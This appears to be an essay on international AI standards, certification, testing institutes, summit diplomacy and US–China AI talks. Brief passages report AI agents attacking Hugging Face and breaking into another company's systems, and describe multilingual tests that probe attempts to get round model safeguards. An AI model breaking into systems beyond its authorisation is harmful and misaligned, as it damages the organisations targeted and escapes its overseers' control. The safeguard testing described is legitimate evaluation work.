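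A shared test method means that testers in different countries use the same tasks, tools, number of attempts and marking rules. Testers in London and Tokyo would give the travel agent the same fares and agree beforehand whether a purchase approved only after it was made counts as a violation. They could then agree on the result, even if they had different views on whether it was good enough.

A shared management process requires a company to take steps such as naming a person responsible for an AI travel agent and recording the agent's mistakes, but it doesn't define how many mistakes are acceptable.

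A shared limit on risk settles that last point, for instance by allowing at most one unauthorised purchase in 10,000 bookings. Governments find it much harder to agree on such a limit. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks become severe. They wanted proposals in time for the Paris summit in February 2025, but that summit ended without common thresholds.

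In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mostly asks for shared test methods, and most of the standards it finds missing are for evaluation. It also sees a need for secure common protocols that AI agents can use to communicate and make payments. With these, a hotel's computer might check that an AI travel agent has its owner's permission to pay. The Panel mentions harmonised safety benchmarks too, but does not ask for a common limit on risk. Bengio and colleagues reported that numerical limits were lacking but did not recommend any. The request for common terminology comes chiefly from António Guterres.

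### How a European standard gets legal effect

The EU depends on technical standards more than most governments do, because the AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms and leaves the detail to standards. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write most of these standards. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, and they have a joint committee on AI called JTC 21.

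EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of these standards to come out. All the dates below except the first two and the last come from catalogue entries for CEN's *prEN 18286* and *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and from Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the future AI Act |
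| 30 April 2025 | Original deadline passes |
| 30 October 2025 | Draft goes to national standards bodies for comments and a first vote |
| 11 June 2026 | Formal vote closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | Standard takes effect under the AI Act, after the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses begin |

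A working group of JTC 21 wrote the text. National standards bodies then collected comments in their own countries and voted on the draft, and the group revised it for the formal vote. At the draft stage, the expected publication date in the catalogue was the end of January 2027, so the later steps went faster than planned. CEN and CENELEC still adopted the standard more than 14 months after the original deadline.

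A standard adopted by CEN and CENELEC gains legal effect under the AI Act only after the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The Commission told the EU Ombudsman that it reviews each finished standard and publishes a reference to it if the result is positive. According to the Commission's revised request for standards, a high-risk system that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers. A company may instead show compliance in another way, but this takes more work and the outcome is less certain.

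The new standard, EN 18286, describes how a company should organise itself, a duty under Article 17 of the Act that is separate from the requirements on the AI system itself. Companies need further standards for those requirements, which include risk management, accuracy and human oversight. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the standard's effect when it claims that it "changes everything". The draft on risk management, CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment only in May 2026. If it moves as fast as EN 18286 did from that stage, the Commission could cite it in about May 2027, roughly seven months before the duties begin. Late standards were one of the reasons the European Union (2026) gave in July for postponing those duties.

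The last step is conformity assessment, which checks that a particular system meets the requirements. For most high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, the developer assesses its own system, though against better criteria than before, then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. The Act requires an outside body only in some cases, such as certain biometric systems and products like medical devices that already need one. National authorities can investigate later, but they will seldom see a system before it goes on sale.

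International AI standards come mainly from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Each participating country has one vote. A final draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The standard has no legal force until a legislature, a regulator or a customer's contract requires it.

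### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023 and covers how an organisation manages AI. It requires the organisation to adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, consider how its systems affect people, audit itself and correct what it finds. To check compliance, certification companies read documents, interview staff and examine samples of the organisation's work. These companies, not ISO, issue the certificates, which usually last three years, with a shorter inspection every year.

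If the travel agent's developer applied for a certificate, an auditor might ask who chose the 50-euro limit, who tests whether the agent keeps to it, and what happens after a violation. A company whose agent overspends 3% of the time could still pass if it had recorded the risk and accepted it under its own criteria. The certificate covers the management system, not how dangerous any model is. It may also cover only one department or product, so a customer has to check its scope.

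Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certificate. In 2026 a configuration error let its models reach real organisations during security tests. The certificate did not guarantee against such errors, so the incident does not mean the auditors were wrong.

Good management still matters. Staff at OpenAI noticed warning signs three times before the attack on Hugging Face, but no one with enough authority put them together. A management standard requires clear responsibilities and a rule for passing warnings upwards. However, staff can ignore even an excellent rule when they are busy, and an annual inspection may well miss this.

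The European standards committee JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 for the EU's AI Act, instead of simply adopting ISO/IEC 42001, because under the ISO standard an organisation manages risks in light of its own objectives, whereas the Act protects other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company with an ISO certificate therefore can't assume that it complies with European law.

### The network of national institutes

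A network of government testing institutes does the work closest to the shared test methods that the UN Panel wants. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI (2026), the British member, lists institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

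The network changed its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the members also changed its mandate. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* adds that Britain took over as coordinator. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. A network that limits itself to measurement is probably easier for the US government to support than one that appears to be preparing regulation.

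One of its joint exercises tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. The participants' technical report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describes how they tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, which covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get round the models' safeguards. People and another AI model then judged the answers.

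The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the differences depended on the type of harm. The AI judge and the human judges did not always agree, and the AI judge's reliability also varied by language. An unsafe rating in Telugu may therefore reflect the model's behavior or the AI judge's poor grasp of the language. The participants concluded that testers need to give human judges clearer instructions and must check an AI judge before relying on its results.

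They also found that translating tests literally is not enough. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives the example of a scam in East Africa, which might be carried out in a local language through a mobile payment service. A test translated from English could ask about cheque fraud in flawless Kiswahili and miss the scams local people are likely to face.

The exercise covered only two models and ten languages, so its results are weak evidence about today's best systems or the other 7,000 or so languages. Its lasting value is that the next team can avoid the same mistakes.

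The network's third exercise, published in July 2025, dealt with AI agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australia's Department of Industry, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). AISI describes the aim as developing common best practices for testing agents, so the exercise did not rank models.

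The United States belongs to the network but is not among the participants listed for either exercise, and China is not a member. The joint methods therefore come mostly from countries that build few of the leading models. This gives American and Chinese officials less reason to treat the results as their own, though it does not make the methods worse.

### The standards exchange

In September 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI published *Governing AI for Humanity*, which proposed an AI standards exchange to bring together standards organisations, companies, civil society groups and members of the future scientific panel. They would keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring AI systems, debate how good those standards were, and identify where new ones were needed.

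Governments accepted the idea of a scientific panel but did not create the exchange. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted the same month, they only called on standards organisations to work together. In July 2025, ISO, IEC and the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, launched an online AI Standards Exchange Database with several hundred standards and related documents. The three organisations also held a summit on AI standards in Seoul that December.

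The database does the first of the three jobs. It helps officials in small ministries, who may not know which standards exist. But they then have to choose between hundreds of documents, many written by organisations with a commercial interest in them. The Advisory Body's more ambitious idea was to include critics who could say that a standard was poor. A database run by standards organisations is unlikely to include such criticism.

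### Would shared standards prevent a race to the bottom?

A simple game can test the UN Panel's claim that shared standards "could mitigate risks" by avoiding a race to the bottom. Two countries, A and B, each choose strict or lax rules for their AI developers. Each outcome has an invented score for each country, and higher scores are better.

| Without a penalty | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
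| A is strict | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A is lax | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is strict, A gets 4 by being lax and 3 by being strict. If B is lax, A gets 1 by being lax and 0 by being strict. A therefore does better by being lax whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both choose lax rules and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

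Now suppose that inspectors can tell when a country is lax, and that laxity costs it 2.

| With a verified penalty of 2 | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| A is lax | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

Strictness is now better for A in both cases (3 beats 2, and 0 beats −1), and likewise for B.

Publishing a common standard doesn't change the numbers in the first table, but penalizing violations does. The penalty works only if it exceeds 1, which is the advantage of being lax in either case. If inspectors catch only some violations, the expected penalty is smaller, so a penalty of 2 works only if they catch more than half. A promise of strict rules therefore achieves little without verification, and the kind needed has so far mostly been proposed rather than put into practice.

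Countries can sometimes keep an agreement without a formal penalty, because they face the same choice every year. Suppose each of two countries stays strict until the other becomes lax, then stays lax permanently. A country that breaks the agreement gains 1 in the first year (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later year (1 instead of 3). Breaking it is worthwhile only for a government that values each year's result at less than a third of the previous year's. But the threat works only if each country notices when the other becomes lax.

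The real situation may be easier than the game suggests, because lax rules also endanger the country that has them. In July, for example, one American company's agents broke into the systems of another company headquartered in the United States. If the payoff for being lax against a strict rival were 2 instead of 4, each country would prefer to be strict as long as the other was. The problem would then be each country's lack of confidence that the other would be strict, and a shared standard with good evidence of compliance might be enough to solve it.

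It may also be harder if the first country to build a far more capable system would win a lasting advantage. Being lax against a strict rival might then be worth 10, so the penalty would have to exceed 7. The threat of future retaliation would also be much weaker, because the winner might no longer need the loser's cooperation.

Somebody also has to impose the penalty, and no court can fine the United States or China for lax AI rules. Losing access to a market is a more realistic penalty, and the European Commission can already impose it. The threat of losing a large market can therefore make foreign developers more careful without a treaty, at least with the products they sell there. It has little effect on models that a company or a military uses only at home.

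Treating the United States and China as the only two players is an acceptable simplification at present, because together they have about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. But governments aren't single decision-makers, and a third country could offer to host developers who dislike both countries' rules.

The claim that common standards "could mitigate" a race is defensible if the standards come with checks and consequences for breaking them. The Panel mostly asks for test methods, which would supply the evidence for such checks. Test methods alone would not stop a race, because two countries can measure their models in the same way and still both release dangerous ones.

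### Arguments against common standards

The game assumes that strict rules are good, but international agreement doesn't guarantee good ones. Standards committees look for wording that nearly everyone can accept, so they often describe what the participants already do. A weak standard may be worse than none, because a company can cite it in court and a government can use it as a reason to do nothing more.

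Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group critical of business lobbying, found in *Bias baked in* (2025) that more than half the members of JTC 21 worked for companies or consultancies. Some of this is unavoidable, since engineers who build AI systems know how to test them. But patients' associations usually can't pay an employee to attend meetings for three years, as large companies can. The Ombudsman asked the European Commission how transparent and inclusive this process is.

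Small firms have a further problem because they usually have to buy the standards. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in access to four toy-safety standards because they formed part of EU law. Applying even a free standard takes staff time, although the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reduces documentation duties for small and medium-sized firms.

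Standards can also lock in requirements while the technology is still changing. If the EU had adopted GPQA Diamond as an official test in 2023, it would have become too easy for the best models well before October 2026, when EN 18286 took effect.

Uniform rules also stop governments from learning from one another's mistakes. New York's deadline for reporting incidents, for example, is much shorter than California's 15 days. After a few years, officials may be able to compare the two states and see whether the shorter deadline produces earlier warnings or just worse reports.

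These objections are strongest against common limits and fixed lists of test questions, and much weaker against shared definitions or a rule that every test report must state which tools the model had and how many attempts it made. New York and California can learn from their different deadlines only if they define "incident" in roughly the same way. Governments that want to experiment therefore have a good reason to agree on how to describe the results.

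The Panel has found that fragmentation also causes problems, including contradictory legal requirements. A developer facing different reporting deadlines in two countries can satisfy both by meeting the stricter one, but it cannot comply with both countries' laws if one requires it to keep certain records and the other requires it to delete them.

### Countries without a say

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a figure from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, that 118 countries are not engaged in major discussions of AI governance. These countries make up about 61% of the UN's 193 members, and most are in the global South.

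*Governing AI for Humanity* compared seven initiatives, including the OECD's AI principles, a G7 statement and the declarations from Bletchley and Seoul. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none. Some of the initiatives were open only to members of a particular group, so a country could be absent without having refused to join. The comparison also predates the UN Panel, the Geneva Dialogue and the New Delhi summit, so the figure of 118 now overstates how many countries have had no part in any discussion, although being invited to a summit is very different from writing a standard.

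Countries that don't help to write standards may get standards that fit them badly. The Panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text. A developer could test its model in English, French and Mandarin and meet an international standard, but the certificate would be of very little use in a country where most people speak none of the three.

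Poorer countries could gain much from good common standards. A ministry that can't afford its own testing institute could rely on results from Singapore or Britain and spend its money on the few questions that only local testers can answer. Kenya is so far the only African country in the international network of AI safety institutes. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, so many would first have to decide who should represent them.

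The Panel mentions regional safety institutes and secondments, in which technical specialists work temporarily at a regulator. A regional institute seems more practical for small countries, since a few specialists could serve several governments. It would still depend on developers for access to their models, and a group of poor countries has less power to demand that access than the EU does.

### Summits, declarations and the Geneva Dialogue

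Governments have met often since 2023. The table lists the main meetings that were meant to be worldwide.

| Meeting | Main result for coordination |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on AI risks |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Companies promised safety frameworks, and ministers promised to work on common risk thresholds |
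| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries endorsed a declaration with voluntary commitments, including the United States and China |
| Geneva, July 2026 | First meeting of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance |

More countries have taken part in the AI summits over time, but the summits' subject has also become broader. Bletchley was an "AI Safety Summit", Paris an "AI Action Summit" and New Delhi an "AI Impact Summit". Countries that worry mainly about access to AI had good reasons to want a broader subject. The change also made agreement easier, because a government can favour useful and trustworthy AI without accepting any limit on what its companies build.

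The Global Dialogue is open to every UN member, which answers part of the complaint about the 118 countries, but it is only for discussion and cannot bind anyone. In its July report, the Panel described existing venues, including the summits and the standards bodies, as "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and asked for more sustained processes. A two-day meeting, with the next one ten months later, falls well short of that. Governments would need a permanent staff or working groups between meetings to agree on something as detailed as a test method.

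In September 2026, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control, which could mean approving every action an AI takes or only supervising it. The declaration could become a standard if the signatories agreed on a measurement, such as the share of planted errors an overseer has to catch.

The United States has more leading AI developers than any other country and objects most firmly to worldwide rules. Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi, and Donald Trump later did the same before Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation." China's president, Xi Jinping, had told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He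 also offered developing countries help and an open-source alternative to Western systems. The offer would give those countries more choice and also spread Chinese technology and the habits that go with it.

The United States cooperates with other governments more than its officials' speeches suggest. It belongs to the network of testing institutes, and the American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat of SC 42. The government seems much more willing to accept technical cooperation, and agreements it negotiates itself, than rules from a body it doesn't control.

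### The US–China dialogue

The most important of those agreements is with China. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026). A few days later, Trump and Xi met at the White House and agreed to set up a channel for urgent warnings about AI incidents, as well as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

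On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is close to the shared test methods the UN Panel wants, and it would involve the two countries that matter most. Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue.

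Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and discussed AI. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on it, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Trump said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would be or when officials would negotiate them. Neither article describes a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials held the promised exchange on testing.

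The clearest result concerns military AI, which lies outside the UN Panel's mandate. Bessent said the US and China had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new commitment covers more but is vaguer, since "major" and "involved" could each mean many things. Neither country has said how the other could verify its compliance.

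The warning channel is also unfinished. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the two governments still had to settle the details. They will have to decide what counts as an incident, how soon to report it, and whether a government must report an accident at one of its own companies. Warning each other quickly will be difficult. OpenAI took nine days to link the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, and a government could not have warned the other side until the company had made that link.
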